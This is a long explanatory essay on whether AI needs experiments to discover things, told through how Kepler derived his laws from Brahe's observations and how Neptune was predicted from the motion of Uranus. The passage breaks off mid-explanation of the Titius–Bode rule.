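# Scientific discoveries made by reasoning over existing evidence, and whether discovery needs new experiments

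## Why are old discoveries cited in the argument over whether AI needs experiments?

Several of the best-known discoveries in astronomy, physics and chemistry came mainly from reasoning about results already on record. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler worked out the shape of the planets' orbits from measurements that the astronomer Tycho Brahe had spent decades making. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used small irregularities in the motion of Uranus to calculate the position of an unseen planet, Neptune. Dmitri Mendeleev left gaps in his table of the chemical elements and described the elements that would fill them. Albert Einstein reached special and general relativity largely through thought experiments and mathematics. Paul Dirac wrote down an equation for the electron that turned out to imply a second particle, the positron, which no experimenter had yet identified. Historians and philosophers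 of science have long studied these cases. More recently, people have begun to cite them in the argument over whether an AI system that has only read what humans wrote can discover anything new about the world, or whether it needs a laboratory.

Much of the argument over whether AI needs experiments goes back to a question from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, an August 2023 interview with the head of the AI company Anthropic, Patel asked why language models, the systems behind chatbots, had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery" when they had more or less all of recorded knowledge in memory. He said a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much medicine would notice that two different things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure. Amodei agreed that there had been no big discoveries. He thought this was partly because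 the models, despite knowing a great deal, which matters a lot in biology, were not quite skilled enough at putting that knowledge together.

The question became widely known in February 2025 through a Marginal Revolution blog post, *Dwarkesh's Question*, which added that Patel had heard no good answers. That June, RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) still reported no example of a language model turning its training text into a new scientific concept. AI systems have since produced major original results, so Patel's version of the question is out of date, but people still disagree about what such systems lack.

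Amodei's answer was about ability. Gwern Branwen, in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), blamed the way the models run, because they stop learning once training ends and do no thinking between requests. Branwen suggests a background loop that draws two pieces of stored knowledge at random, has one model look for a non-obvious link between them, has another discard the dull results, and adds the rest to the store. Almost all the combinations would be useless, and Branwen guesses that the loop might cost up to twenty times as much as ordinary use. The loop takes no new measurements, so if Branwen is right, more thinking about existing knowledge would be enough to get new ideas. The rival answer is that text-trained systems lack feedback from experiment, and that no amount of thinking can make up for that.

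### The case for experiments

Fifteen years before Patel's interview, the technology writer Kevin Kelly made this case in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on the blog The Technium. Kelly was attacking a forecast in which a smarter-than-human machine solves protein folding within hours, emails orders for custom proteins to laboratories and has working nanotechnology a few days later. Kelly used "thinkism" to mean the belief behind this forecast, that intelligence alone solves problems. Kelly argued that no intelligence could work out how the human body works by reading the whole scientific literature, because much of the data needed to form the right hypothesis does not exist yet. Kelly also wrote that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles "without a Collider".

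Kelly conflated two claims here. The first is that experiments on living cells can go no faster than the cells themselves, and that a fast computer simulation doesn't remove this limit, because someone has to check it against real cells. That seems right, and nothing in the history of astronomy counts against it. The second is that thinking about existing results yields no new knowledge at all, which is what the collider remark means if read as a general rule. Kepler and Einstein appear to refute this second claim. Kelly's later restatement in *The Thinkism Fallacy*, that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient, is easier to defend.

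Periodic Labs, an American company that builds AI systems and automated laboratories for them to run, used almost the same words when it launched in 2025. It wrote in its founding statement, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), that "intelligence is necessary, but not sufficient" and that new knowledge comes when ideas turn out to agree with reality. The founders expect their laboratories to supply data that exist nowhere else, including the negative results that scientists seldom publish. The venture capital firm a16z, one of the company's investors, gave a more specific reason in *Investing in Periodic Labs*. It said that published figures for formation enthalpy, the heat a compound releases or absorbs as it forms from its elements, are too noisy to train models that predict well enough.

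These are interested parties. Periodic Labs sells experiment-based AI and started with $300 million to build it, according to Maginative's *Periodic Labs launches with $300M to build an “AI scientist”*. The point about enthalpies could still be correct, but it concerns the quality of the records in one field. Brahe's records were very good, so an argument from bad data does not apply to cases like his.

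The most developed version of the argument comes from David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that systems trained on human text are running out of good text to learn from, and that a real breakthrough lies outside that text by definition. They add that having human experts grade a system's ideas doesn't help, because the system then cannot discover anything the graders fail to appreciate. In their view, it needs "grounded" rewards, which are signals from the world itself, such as a measured carbon dioxide level or the tensile strength of a material.

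Silver and Sutton suggest that a machine trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits. One trained on the thought of 1,000 years ago might appeal to God, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago might use Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each of these ways of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Silver and Sutton argue that a machine without this contact with the world would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

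Two things about this argument need care. Silver and Sutton use "experience" for more than laboratory work. Sutton has defined it, in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, as "the data you get when you interact with the world", yet one of the main examples in the 2025 paper is AlphaProof, a mathematical system that started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working against a program that checks proofs. No one measured anything for that. In mathematics a checker can give the verdict that in physics has to come from nature. The other difficulty is historical. Physicists left Newton's mechanics behind in two directions, and while quantum mechanics grew out of a mass of laboratory results, general relativity is the standard example of a theory that did not. (Silver, too, now has money at stake: *Learning from Experience* (2026) puts the first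 funding round of Ineffable Intelligence, the company Silver left Google DeepMind to found, at a reported one billion dollars or so.)

### The argument from history

Set out in steps, the reply to Kelly, Periodic Labs and Silver and Sutton looks like this:

1. Kepler, Le Verrier, Mendeleev, Einstein and Dirac each found out something new and true about the physical world.
2. None of them ran an experiment to do it. They reasoned from results that others had already recorded.
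3. An AI trained on the written record has such results too, and can reason about them.

A discovery does not always need new experiments, and the lack of a laboratory does not by itself keep an AI from making one.

The conclusion is modest. One sound case would be enough to refute "nothing new without a collider", but we would learn little from all five about how often such discoveries happen, or whether they could happen with ageing cells. The second premise is a claim about what five people did, and it needs checking against the record in each case. The third could be checked with a rediscovery test, in which a machine is given only the evidence available before a known discovery to see whether it can make that discovery. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed this test, as have Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld in *The Einstein Test* (2025).

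Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, made a well-known version of the argument before the current debate, in *Einstein's Speed* (2008). He argued that Einstein had almost no measurements to guide him to general relativity apart from an oddity in Mercury's orbit, which he used only as a check at the end. Instead, Einstein worked from the known laws of physics, which resemble one another in ways that helped him guess the form of the next one. In Yudkowsky's view, Einstein was still reasoning from data, but got more out of it than other people did. Yudkowsky imagines another Earth where physicists reach the same equations decades later, after flying atomic clocks in aeroplanes and repeatedly patching their old theory. They then insist that nobody could have found the equations from Mercury's orbit alone.

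Kepler has come into the argument more recently. Panchekha writes in *Can LLMs accelerate science?* that the data existed before Kepler, who "just had to do analysis". In *Terence Tao*, a 2026 interview with the mathematician, Patel called Kepler a "high-temperature LLM" (a higher temperature setting makes a language model's output more random). In Patel's view, Kepler tried odd relationships for twenty years and could tell which were good by checking them against Brahe's data. Tao answered that Brahe deserves celebrating too, because his observations were ten times more precise than any before them and Kepler could not have got his result without that extra decimal place.

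### What "no experiments" and "enough evidence" can mean

Tao's reply shows that the second premise is ambiguous. It could mean only that the thinker made no observations, or it could make the much stronger claim that no purpose-made observations were needed because records kept for other reasons happened to contain the answer. The weaker reading can be true of Kepler even though the discovery as a whole depended on one of the most expensive observing programmes of its age. An AI that only reads is in Kepler's position only where someone like Brahe has already made the observations, so Kepler's example doesn't show that it could make discoveries elsewhere.

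"Existing evidence" here means observations and results already on record when the reasoning began. A "new experiment" is any observation or measurement that someone made after forming the idea, or in order to form it. This definition is broader than the usual one because it includes astronomical observations. An astronomer who points a telescope at the spot where a planet should be is testing a prediction, just as a chemist does in the lab.

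"Enough evidence" is also ambiguous. Existing evidence may be enough for someone to propose the correct theory, or enough to justify believing it without further tests. The idea that the Earth goes round the Sun illustrates the difference. Aristarchus proposed it in the third century BC. Critics objected that the stars should then appear to shift over the year, and nobody measured that shift until 1838. Yet astronomers had accepted a moving Earth long before 1838, and in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Michael Nielsen* (2026), Patel asked the physicist Michael Nielsen why. Nielsen's partial answer was that Newton's theory had already explained the planets, falling bodies and the tides with a single set of ideas. On that account, the evidence became enough to justify the theory many centuries after Aristarchus proposed it, but well before the decisive measurement.

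Yudkowsky thinks the gap is usually small, based on an argument from probability theory. Suppose a billion theories are equally likely initially. Evidence has to favour the true one by a factor of about a billion just to make it as likely as all the others combined, and a further factor of a thousand then makes it nearly certain. Most of the evidence is needed to single out the true theory, so someone who has used the evidence to find it probably has nearly enough to believe it.

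The weak point is the phrase "whom the evidence has led", because people also arrive at theories by luck or taste. Kepler was at first just as enthusiastic about a wrong scheme that fitted the planets' orbits around nested cubes and pyramids. Yudkowsky accepts some of this. He notes that the people remembered in history are those who got there first on the least evidence, and that armchair reasoning has often failed, but he doubts that luck explains someone who succeeded several times in a row, as Einstein did. The difference between proposing a theory and justifying it matters a good deal for AI. Tao thinks AI has already made ideas almost effortless to produce, which leaves checking them as the bottleneck.

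### Anomaly, abduction and accommodation

An anomaly is a measured difference between what an accepted theory predicts and what observers find. Examples include Uranus straying from its calculated path and the slow turning of Mercury's orbit.

Abduction is inference from a puzzling fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. For example, Uranus strays from its predicted orbit, and the pull of an unseen planet would explain this, so there may be such a planet. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished abduction from deduction, which draws out what must follow from premises, and from induction, which generalises from many instances. Abduction can lead to a false conclusion. Astronomers reasoned in the same way from Mercury's orbit to a planet they named Vulcan, which does not exist.

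The term matters for the third premise because some researchers deny that language models can do what it describes. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, grants that a model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity from them, but holds that it could not have come up with the assumptions, because Newton's theory was so accurate that a learning system would have had hardly any error to correct. Zahavy starts from the same fact as Yudkowsky, that Einstein had very little data, and draws a pessimistic conclusion about present AI from it. But Zahavy proposes a model that can simulate the physical world internally, as Einstein did in thought experiments, not a laboratory, so even this argument against language models gives Kelly only limited support.

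Accommodation means fitting a theory to facts already known, as opposed to predicting facts not yet known. Tao's example of accommodation is a number pattern that Johann Bode, an eighteenth-century astronomer, found to match the known planets' distances from the Sun. The pattern then correctly gave the distance of Uranus, and later that of Ceres, the first asteroid. This looked like impressive confirmation until Neptune was found far from where the pattern put it. Anyone who reasons only from existing evidence can be misled in this way, because a rule can fit a handful of numbers by chance.

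Four questions help to classify an old discovery. The first is what evidence was available when the reasoning began, which can be hard to establish. Zahavy presents special relativity as Einstein's way out of the Michelson–Morley experiment, an attempt in the 1880s to detect the Earth's motion through the "ether" that was supposed to carry light, whereas Nielsen says that the experiment did not decide anything for Einstein. The second question is who had gathered the evidence and why, which distinguishes using measurements that someone else made for the purpose from using whatever happens to be available. The third is what the thinker inferred from the evidence, including any wrong turns. The fourth is what new observation followed. If contemporaries had good reason to believe the theory before that observation came in, the existing evidence had supported the theory as well as suggested it.

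## How did Kepler get his laws out of Brahe's observations?

Kepler's three laws describe how the planets move round the Sun. In modern wording they are:

1. A planet's orbit is an ellipse (an evenly flattened circle), and the Sun sits at one of its two foci, which are points on the long axis at equal distances from the centre.
2. The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the planet moves faster when it is closer to the Sun.
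3. The square of a planet's period, the time it takes to go round once, is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun.

Kepler published the ellipse and the area law in 1609 in the *Astronomia nova*, a book about Mars, and the period law in 1619. Brahe's logbooks recorded the direction in which Mars appeared from Earth on particular nights. They contained no distances, and the Earth was itself moving along a path that astronomers had slightly wrong. Kepler therefore couldn't have plotted the observations and noticed an ellipse, as popular accounts often claim. He had to work out the orbits of Earth and Mars together, using a rough version of each to improve the other.

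### Why Brahe spent so long on Mars

Brahe wanted to test Copernicus's system by measuring the distance to Mars. In Ptolemy's system, with the Earth at the centre, Mars never comes closer to us than the Sun does, but in Copernicus's it comes to within about half the Sun's distance. *The great Martian catastrophe and how Kepler fixed it* (Gingerich, 2011) describes how Brahe tried to make the measurement. He would sight Mars against the stars soon after sunset and again shortly before sunrise. A nearby planet should shift slightly between the two sightings, and the size of the shift would give its distance.

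The plan could not have worked, because the Sun and planets are about twenty times further away than astronomers then believed and no naked-eye instrument could detect the shift. Brahe didn't know this. After failing in 1582, he improved his instruments and tried again in 1585, but the shift came out negative, which no real distance could produce. He blamed the bending of light by the air near the horizon and drew up tables to correct for it. In 1587 he got the Copernican answer and announced it in letters. Then he found that it came from an error in his correction tables, and he stopped mentioning it.

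Kepler's evidence therefore came largely from an experiment that had failed to do what Brahe designed it for. Brahe wanted to measure very small angles when Mars was closest to Earth, on successive returns of the planet, and Kepler needed nearly the same observations for a different reason.

Brahe boasted that King Frederik II of Denmark had spent a ton of gold on the observatory. Its most impressive instrument was a graduated ring 2.7 metres across, which Brahe could turn to take a second, independent reading in under a minute. According to Michigan State University lecture slides, he also measured how far his instruments bent under their own weight, corrected for it, and recorded planetary positions for twenty years. His typical error was 2 arcminutes or less, compared with an older standard of about 10. (An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, and the full Moon is about 30 arcminutes wide.)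 On these figures, the improvement was closer to fivefold than the tenfold that Terence Tao credits to Brahe.

Brahe's records also showed how inaccurate the existing theories were. In August 1593 he found Mars more than 4 degrees from its place in the Copernican tables and more than 5 degrees, in the opposite direction, from its place in the Ptolemaic ones.

### The nested solids

Kepler came to Brahe hoping to confirm his mistaken scheme of nested solids. In 1595, as a 23-year-old schoolteacher in Graz, he had asked why there were exactly six planets. Six planets have five gaps between them, and geometry allows exactly five regular solids, such as the cube, whose faces are all identical. Kepler proposed that each gap was just wide enough to hold one of the solids, with one planet's sphere fitting around it and the next planet's sphere inside it.

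He then checked this against Copernicus's distances. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Johannes Kepler* (2008) gives the results. A tetrahedron between Jupiter and Mars requires a ratio of 0.333 between the inner and outer spheres, and Copernicus had 0.333. An icosahedron between Earth and Venus requires 0.795, and Copernicus had 0.794. The dodecahedron between Mars and Earth was off by 5 percent. The cube between Saturn and Jupiter was off by 9 percent, an error Kepler excused because the two planets are so far away. The octahedron fit Mercury badly, so he used a different inner sphere that came within about 2 percent.

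Kepler's earlier theory, that the five regular solids set the spacing of the planets' orbits, came from work much like the work that made him famous. He took numbers already on record, looked for a regularity, did the arithmetic and found good agreement. But the five solids can be arranged in 120 orders, and Kepler also made a special rule for Mercury and excused a poor fit for Jupiter, so the agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. Uranus, discovered in 1781, was a seventh planet, and there was no sixth regular solid to place between its orbit and Saturn's.

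Kepler suspected that Copernicus's distances were wrong where the solids didn't fit, and he wanted Brahe's data to get more accurate ones. He could blame any misfit on the data if they were poor, but he mostly couldn't with Brahe's, and I think he couldn't do so at all for Mars.

### A circle that gave the right directions

Kepler reached Brahe's castle outside Prague in February 1600, and Brahe put him to work on Mars. This was lucky, because Mars has a less circular orbit than any other planet Brahe could observe well. They worked together for less than ten months in all before Brahe died in October 1601.

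Kepler began with a traditional model in which Mars moves on a circle, with the Sun a little to one side of the centre. On the other side is the equant, an empty point from which Mars would appear to move at a steady rate. Ptolemy had put the centre halfway between the two points, but Kepler let it fall anywhere on the line between them. Earlier astronomers had measured everything from the centre of the Earth's orbit, but Kepler measured from the Sun itself, because he believed that the Sun drove the planets and that an empty point could not drive anything.

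To fit the model, Kepler needed the direction of Mars as seen from the Sun. Brahe had observed Mars only from the Earth, but the two directions coincide at opposition, when the Earth passes between the Sun and Mars, about every 26 months. Kepler had twelve oppositions, ten from Brahe's records for 1580 to 1600 and two that he observed himself in 1602 and 1604. He already had a good version of the model by 1601, so his own two observations count as new experiments, though minor ones.

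The model had four unknown quantities, so Kepler needed four oppositions to fix them. There was no direct method of solution, so he guessed, calculated whether the four positions of Mars lay on one circle with its centre on the right line, adjusted the guess and started again, at least seventy times. According to Tufts University's lecture notes *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* (2014), the model's error on the eight oppositions he had not used for the fit was less than one arcminute on average and 2 arcminutes 12 seconds at worst. The model was about as accurate as Brahe's observations.

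Then Kepler checked the distances. Away from opposition, the Sun, the Earth and Mars form a triangle. Kepler knew its angles and roughly how far the Earth was from the Sun, so he could calculate how far away Mars was. These distances put the centre of the orbit near the halfway point between the Sun and the equant, where Ptolemy would have placed it, but the fitted model put it a little over 0.6 of the way from the Sun to the equant. Kepler's split was very close to the one that gives the best directions, which a modern reconstruction in Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 26* (2026) finds to be 5:3, or 0.625 of the way. The mismatch therefore came from the model itself, since no model of this kind could get both the directions and the distances right.

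When Kepler moved the centre to the halfway point, the model's directions were wrong by up to 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the Moon. That error would have been acceptable by the older standard of 10 arcminutes. But Kepler trusted Brahe's observations too much to accept the model, and he later wrote that those 8 arcminutes alone had led to "a total reformation of astronomy".

Kepler kept the false model as a calculating tool, which he called the "vicarious hypothesis". He could use it to find the direction of Mars from the Sun on any date, and he relied on it for almost all the work that followed.

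### Moving the Earth

Mars orbits the Sun in 687 days, while the Earth takes about 730 days to orbit it twice. So after 687 days, Mars is back at the same point, but the Earth is 43 days short of where it started. Two sightings of Mars 687 days apart therefore show it at the same point from two different places on the Earth's orbit.

Kepler searched Brahe's logbooks for sets of such sightings. For each date he knew the directions of the Sun and Mars from the Earth and, from the vicarious hypothesis, the direction of Mars from the Sun. These directions fix the shape of the triangle formed by the three bodies, and so give the Earth's distance from the Sun as a fraction of Mars's distance from the Sun. Three dates gave him three points on the Earth's orbit, and he could draw a circle through them.

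Astronomers had assumed that the Earth, unlike the other planets, moved at constant speed round an off-centre circle. Kepler thought it should speed up near the Sun as the others did, in which case the circle had to be only half as far off centre. Brahe's figure for the offset was 0.0358 of the orbit's radius. Kepler's triangles gave values that varied widely, from 0.0153 to 0.025, but all were closer to half of Brahe's figure than to the full figure. He adopted half, 0.018, rather than averaging his results.

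This change improved predictions of Mars's position more than the ellipse did. Gingerich estimates that it cut the largest errors from nearly 5 degrees to about half a degree, and that the ellipse later reduced them to about 2 arcminutes.

Kepler also tried to confirm the change with a measurement of his own. If the Earth's distance from the Sun varies less than people had thought, the Sun's apparent size should also vary less over the year. He built an instrument to measure this, but the results were less convincing than he had hoped. So Kepler did run an experiment, though it did not settle the matter.

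Kepler arranged the *Astronomia nova* to persuade, though it reads like a diary. It presents the vicarious hypothesis before the work on the Earth's orbit. Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 25* (2026), drawing on the historian James Voelkel, points out that this almost reverses the order in which Kepler did the work.

### From the area law to the ellipse

Kepler needed a rule for speed to replace the equant. He imagined that the Sun rotates and sweeps the planets along with a magnetic force that weakens with distance, so that a planet's speed is inversely proportional to its distance from the Sun. If the orbit is divided into short arcs of equal length, the time a planet spends on each arc is then proportional to its distance from the Sun there, and the time for a longer stretch is proportional to the sum of those distances. Kepler did not have calculus, so he had to add them up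 one degree at a time.

To save labour, he used the area swept out by the line from the Sun in place of this sum. He knew the two were not quite equal, but for the Earth's orbit the shortcut agreed with Brahe's solar theory to within 34 arcseconds. The shortcut was the correct law. If *v* is the part of a planet's speed at right angles to the line from the Sun, then in a short time *t* at distance *r* the line sweeps out a thin triangle of area ½*rvt*. Equal areas in equal times therefore mean that *v* is proportional to 1/*r*. Kepler had taken the planet's whole speed to be proportional to 1/*r*, which holds only at the nearest and farthest points of the orbit.

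When Kepler applied the area law to a circular orbit for Mars, the predicted positions were again off by about 8 arcminutes, ahead of the planet in one part of the orbit and behind it in another. The model made Mars move too fast near the points closest to and farthest from the Sun, and too slowly along the sides. Since area stands for time in this law, Mars would pass the sides sooner if the orbit enclosed less area there, so the orbit had to be narrower than a circle.

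Distances that Kepler calculated from observations supported this. The website Kepler's Discovery lists three, which put Mars 380, 783 and 789 units closer to the Sun than a circular orbit would, where the distance from the Earth to the Sun is 100,000 units. His working notes show that he first thought the difference was his own mistake.

He next tried an egg-shaped orbit, narrower at one end, which he derived from a physical theory of how Mars might steer itself. Its areas were too hard to calculate, so he approximated the egg with an ellipse. In July 1603 he wrote to the astronomer David Fabricius that if the orbit were a perfect ellipse, the work of the ancient Greek geometers would be enough to solve the problem. The approximating ellipse was narrower than the circle by 858 parts in 100,000, and it again gave errors of about 8 arcminutes, this time in the opposite direction. The true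 orbit therefore had to lie about halfway between the circle and this ellipse, narrower than the circle by 429 parts.

Even then Kepler did not simply adopt the ellipse in the middle. He had written fifty-one chapters of his book by early 1605 without it, because he saw no physical reason for a planet to follow one. The clue was a number. When Mars is a quarter of the way round a circular orbit, its distance from the Sun is √(1 + *e*²) times the radius, where *e* is the Sun's offset from the centre. For Mars *e* is about 0.0926, which makes the distance 1.00429. The excess was exactly the 429 parts he needed to remove. This suggested a general rule:

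*r* = *a*(1 + *e* cos *x*)

Here *r* is the distance of Mars from the Sun, *a* is the radius of the circle and *x* is the angle at the circle's centre, measured from the point farthest from the Sun. Kepler liked the rule because it made the distance grow and shrink smoothly, as a magnetic pull might. He first marked the distances along the wrong lines and got a "puffy-cheeked" curve. When he marked them correctly, he got an exact ellipse, on which the area law also held exactly. He compared the result with 28 of Brahe's observations, and the average discrepancy was under 3 arcminutes.

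### How well the observations supported an ellipse

Brahe's observations were enough to justify an oval orbit but not to single out an ellipse. Gingerich writes that several other ovals would have fitted equally well, and Fabricius told Kepler that he could match the observations with a set of circles. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, even the puffy-cheeked curve agrees with Brahe's data, and Kepler rejected it only because he miscalculated. Newton later remarked that Kepler knew the orbit to be oval and "guest it to be elliptical".

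Kepler chose the ellipse because it suited his magnetic theory of planetary motion, which was wrong. *Lambert's problem in orbital dynamics* (2025) reports the view that he was also lucky with his data. Brahe's measurements were precise enough to show that the orbit was not a circle, but too coarse to show the small disturbances caused by other planets, which might have misled him.

The Tufts University notes defend Kepler against Newton, arguing that he did not try curves at random until one fitted. He adopted the area law as a working hypothesis, and under that hypothesis the observations allowed only orbits extremely close to one particular ellipse. He also reached the same ellipse through the distance rule, which did not depend on the area law. This seems to justify his provisional use of the ellipse in 1609, but it doesn't show that he or anyone else had established by then that the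 orbit was exactly an ellipse.

William Donahue, who translated the *Astronomia nova* into English, reported in 1988 that Kepler had computed figures in one published table from the ellipse but presented them as independent results of triangulation. According to Donahue, as quoted in Kepler's Discovery, triangulation was "too imprecise" to determine the orbit, and Kepler used it only as a guide. Distances actually found by triangulation had errors of 100 to 200 units, small enough to show that Mars came inside the circle by several hundred units but too large to trace the curve. Donahue's finding removes what looked like the most direct evidence for the ellipse. It does not affect the case for an oval or the close agreement between the ellipse and the directions that Brahe recorded.

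Kepler concluded with hardly any evidence that the other planets also move in ellipses, arguing that "the harmony of nature" required them to behave alike. Brahe's observations could not have shown that their orbits were elliptical. Tufts University's *Kepler's Planetary System and the Rudolphine Tables* (2014) explains that the orbits of Jupiter and Saturn are too nearly circular for the data to distinguish an ellipse from an off-centre circle, and that Kepler could not repeat his method on Venus and Mercury because they never come to opposition.

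### The third law

Kepler had wanted a rule linking the planets' periods to their distances from the Sun since his book on the nested solids, and he dated his discovery of the period law to 8 March 1618. With the period *T* in years and the average distance *a* in multiples of the Earth's, the law is *T*² = *a*³. For Mars, *T* is 1.881 and *a* is 1.524, so *T*² = 1.881² ≈ 3.54 and *a*³ = 1.524³ ≈ 3.54. For the Earth both numbers are 1 by definition, and they also match for the other four planets Kepler knew.

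Kepler did not need Brahe's observations to find the third law. In 1596 he had proposed a wrong rule, in which the ratio of two neighbouring planets' distances equals the shorter period divided by the average of the two periods. The table compares that rule and the third law with Copernicus's distances, which Kepler had at the time.

| Pair of planets | Ratio of distances from Copernicus | Kepler's 1596 rule | Third law |
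|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter / Saturn | 0.572 | 0.574 | 0.545 |
| Mars / Jupiter | 0.290 | 0.274 | 0.293 |
| Earth / Mars | 0.658 | 0.694 | 0.656 |
| Venus / Earth | 0.719 | 0.762 | 0.723 |
| Mercury / Venus | 0.500 | 0.563 | 0.535 |

The third law fits better in four cases out of five, with an average error of under 3 percent against about 6. So the evidence was enough to propose the law 22 years before Kepler did, but hardly enough to justify it, because the law is off by 7 percent for Mercury and nearly 5 percent for Saturn, errors of the sort Kepler had excused in the nested solids. Brahe's data brought the errors in the distances below half a percent. Even so, the law rested on six planets and a rough match for the four known moons of Jupiter. Later computer programs have recovered it from a similarly small table.

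### Did Kepler only describe the facts?

*History, Discovery and Induction* (Lugg, 1989) describes a nineteenth-century dispute between the British philosophers William Whewell and John Stuart Mill over what Kepler had contributed. Mill held that Kepler had only described the facts, since Mars moved in an ellipse and someone with good enough eyes, in the right place, could have watched it do so. On this view, Kepler's only inference was that Mars would continue along the same path. Whewell replied that any competent astronomer could have made that inference. The hard part, he argued, was for Kepler to bring to the observations the idea of an ellipse, which was "supplied by his own mind" and connected facts that had been separate.

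In *Kinds of Reasoning*, Peirce thought that Mill could not have read the *Astronomia nova*. To Peirce, Mill seemed to imagine that Brahe had supplied the positions of Mars in space, when Kepler had only its apparent places in the sky. Peirce stressed that Kepler always had a theory that was nearly right, and changed it each time for a definite reason. He called Kepler's work "the greatest piece of Retroductive reasoning ever performed". Retroduction was another of his names for abduction.

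Peirce was right about the facts, and they count heavily against Mill. Nobody could have read the distances of Mars from Brahe's logbooks without first assuming something about how the Earth and Mars move. Whewell's version also needs correcting, because the ellipse was an ancient idea and Kepler used one as a calculating aid long before he believed that Mars followed it. Whewell himself recorded in his history of science that Kepler first used both the area law and the ellipse as conveniences. Kepler's contribution was mostly the long series of corrections that turned them into a theory.

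Mill's description suits the third law much better, because Kepler already had a table of the periods and distances and had to find the formula. Patel's comparison of Kepler to a language model trying odd relationships also suits the third law and the nested solids, but not the work on Mars, where Kepler used each error to work out what to change next.

### What tested the laws afterwards

The *Astronomia nova* persuaded hardly anyone in 1609. It was extremely hard to follow, few copies circulated, and Brahe's heirs controlled the observations a reader would have needed to check it. In the following decade, nobody except Kepler seems to have adopted both the ellipse and the area law.

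Kepler's predictions did more to win people over. In 1593 Brahe had found Mars far from its predicted place. When Mars returned to the same position in August 1625, the old tables were again wrong by nearly 5 degrees, and Kepler's corrected orbit for the Earth removed the error. Two years later he published the *Rudolphine Tables*, from which astronomers could calculate the position of any planet on any date. They were between ten and a hundred times more accurate than earlier tables. This accuracy was strong evidence for Kepler's scheme as a whole, but it could not show that the Earth moved, because his improvements worked equally well in Brahe's system, where the Sun circles the Earth.

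Kepler also predicted that Mercury would cross the face of the Sun on 7 November 1631. He died in 1630, but on the predicted day the French astronomer Pierre Gassendi, watching from Paris, saw a small black dot on the Sun. He took it for a sunspot until he noticed that it was moving too fast. Kepler's tables had misplaced Mercury by a fraction of a degree, and the older tables by several degrees. Mercury was a harder test of Kepler's laws than Mars, because its orbit is the least circular of the six planets then known and Brahe's observations of it, made low in the sky, were among his worst.

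## How was Neptune found by calculation, and why did the same method fail for Vulcan?

Kepler's ellipses are only approximately right because the planets also pull on one another. Brahe's observations were too coarse to show this effect, but by the early 1800s astronomers could measure it and predict it from Newton's theory of gravity. In the 1840s Uranus was 50 to 100 arcseconds from its predicted position (an arcsecond is a sixtieth of an arcminute). This discrepancy was smaller than Brahe's typical error, but it was enough to lead Le Verrier to Neptune.

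### The trouble with Uranus

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, but other astronomers had already seen it and mistaken it for a star. Krajnović (2016), in *The contrivance of Neptune*, counts 17 such observations, going back to 1690. They mattered because Uranus takes 84 years to orbit the Sun, so without them astronomers in 1845 would have had less than one full orbit to work from.

The French astronomer Alexis Bouvard could not find one orbit for Uranus that fitted both the old and newer sightings, even after allowing for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. He blamed the old sightings, but new observations soon disagreed with his tables too. Over the whole record, the error in the planet's predicted position grew until about 1800, shrank in the 1820s, almost vanished around 1830 and was larger than ever by the 1840s. In 1838 George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, found that the tables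 also gave the wrong distance from the Sun.

Astronomers considered several explanations for the errors in Uranus's predicted positions. A comet might have struck the planet around 1781, but a single impact would have changed its orbit only once, and the errors kept changing. A thin fluid filling space might be slowing Uranus, or a heavy moon might be pulling on it, but neither idea fitted the observations, which spanned more than a century. The remaining possibilities were that gravity followed a different law so far from the Sun, or that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus.

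John Couch Adams, a young Cambridge mathematician, worked on the problem at about the same time as Le Verrier, and both proposed an unseen planet as the explanation. In a later memoir, Adams explained that the law of gravitation was too firmly established to give up until other explanations had failed. He also complained that the rival ideas, unlike an unseen planet, did not lend themselves to exact calculation.

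### Working back from the disturbance

Astronomers knew how to calculate the effect of a known planet on Uranus. Adams and Le Verrier had to work backward from the disturbance in Uranus's orbit to the mass and orbit of whatever was causing it. *Towards Strong AI* (2024) classes this as an inverse problem, the modern term for a problem of inferring causes from their effects.

It was hard mainly because nobody knew how Uranus would have moved on its own. Astronomers had fitted its orbit to positions that the unseen planet had already disturbed. Krajnović gives a modern formula for the error in Uranus's direction, as seen from the Sun:

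error = −γ sin[2(*U* − *N*)*t*] + β₁(*U* − *N*)*t* + β₂ + β₃ sin(*Ut*) + β₄ cos(*Ut*)

Here *t* is the time since about 1822, when Uranus overtook Neptune, and *U* and *N* are the angular speeds of the two planets. The first term is Neptune's pull, and γ depends on Neptune's mass and distance. The other four terms correct the orbit astronomers had assumed for Uranus. The seven unknowns are Neptune's mass, its period, the date of the overtaking and the four β's.

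Krajnović's fit to the old observations gives about 550 arcseconds for γ and about 505 for β₃, both far larger than the error astronomers saw. Neptune takes almost twice as long as Uranus to orbit the Sun, so 2(*U* − *N*) nearly equals *U*. The two large waves therefore have almost the same period, and because they had opposite signs, they nearly cancelled in the early 1800s. About nine-tenths of Neptune's effect looked like a slight error in the shape of Uranus's orbit, and Adams and Le Verrier had to work from the rest.

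Le Verrier reduced the unknowns by making assumptions. He showed that the planet could not lie inside Uranus's orbit and placed it in the same plane as the other planets. He also needed a starting value for its distance, because a heavy planet far away pulls on Uranus about as hard as a lighter one closer in. He and Adams both took this from Bode's number pattern, now usually called the Titius–Bode rule. In astronomical units (au), where 1 au is the Earth's average distance from the Sun, the rule is:

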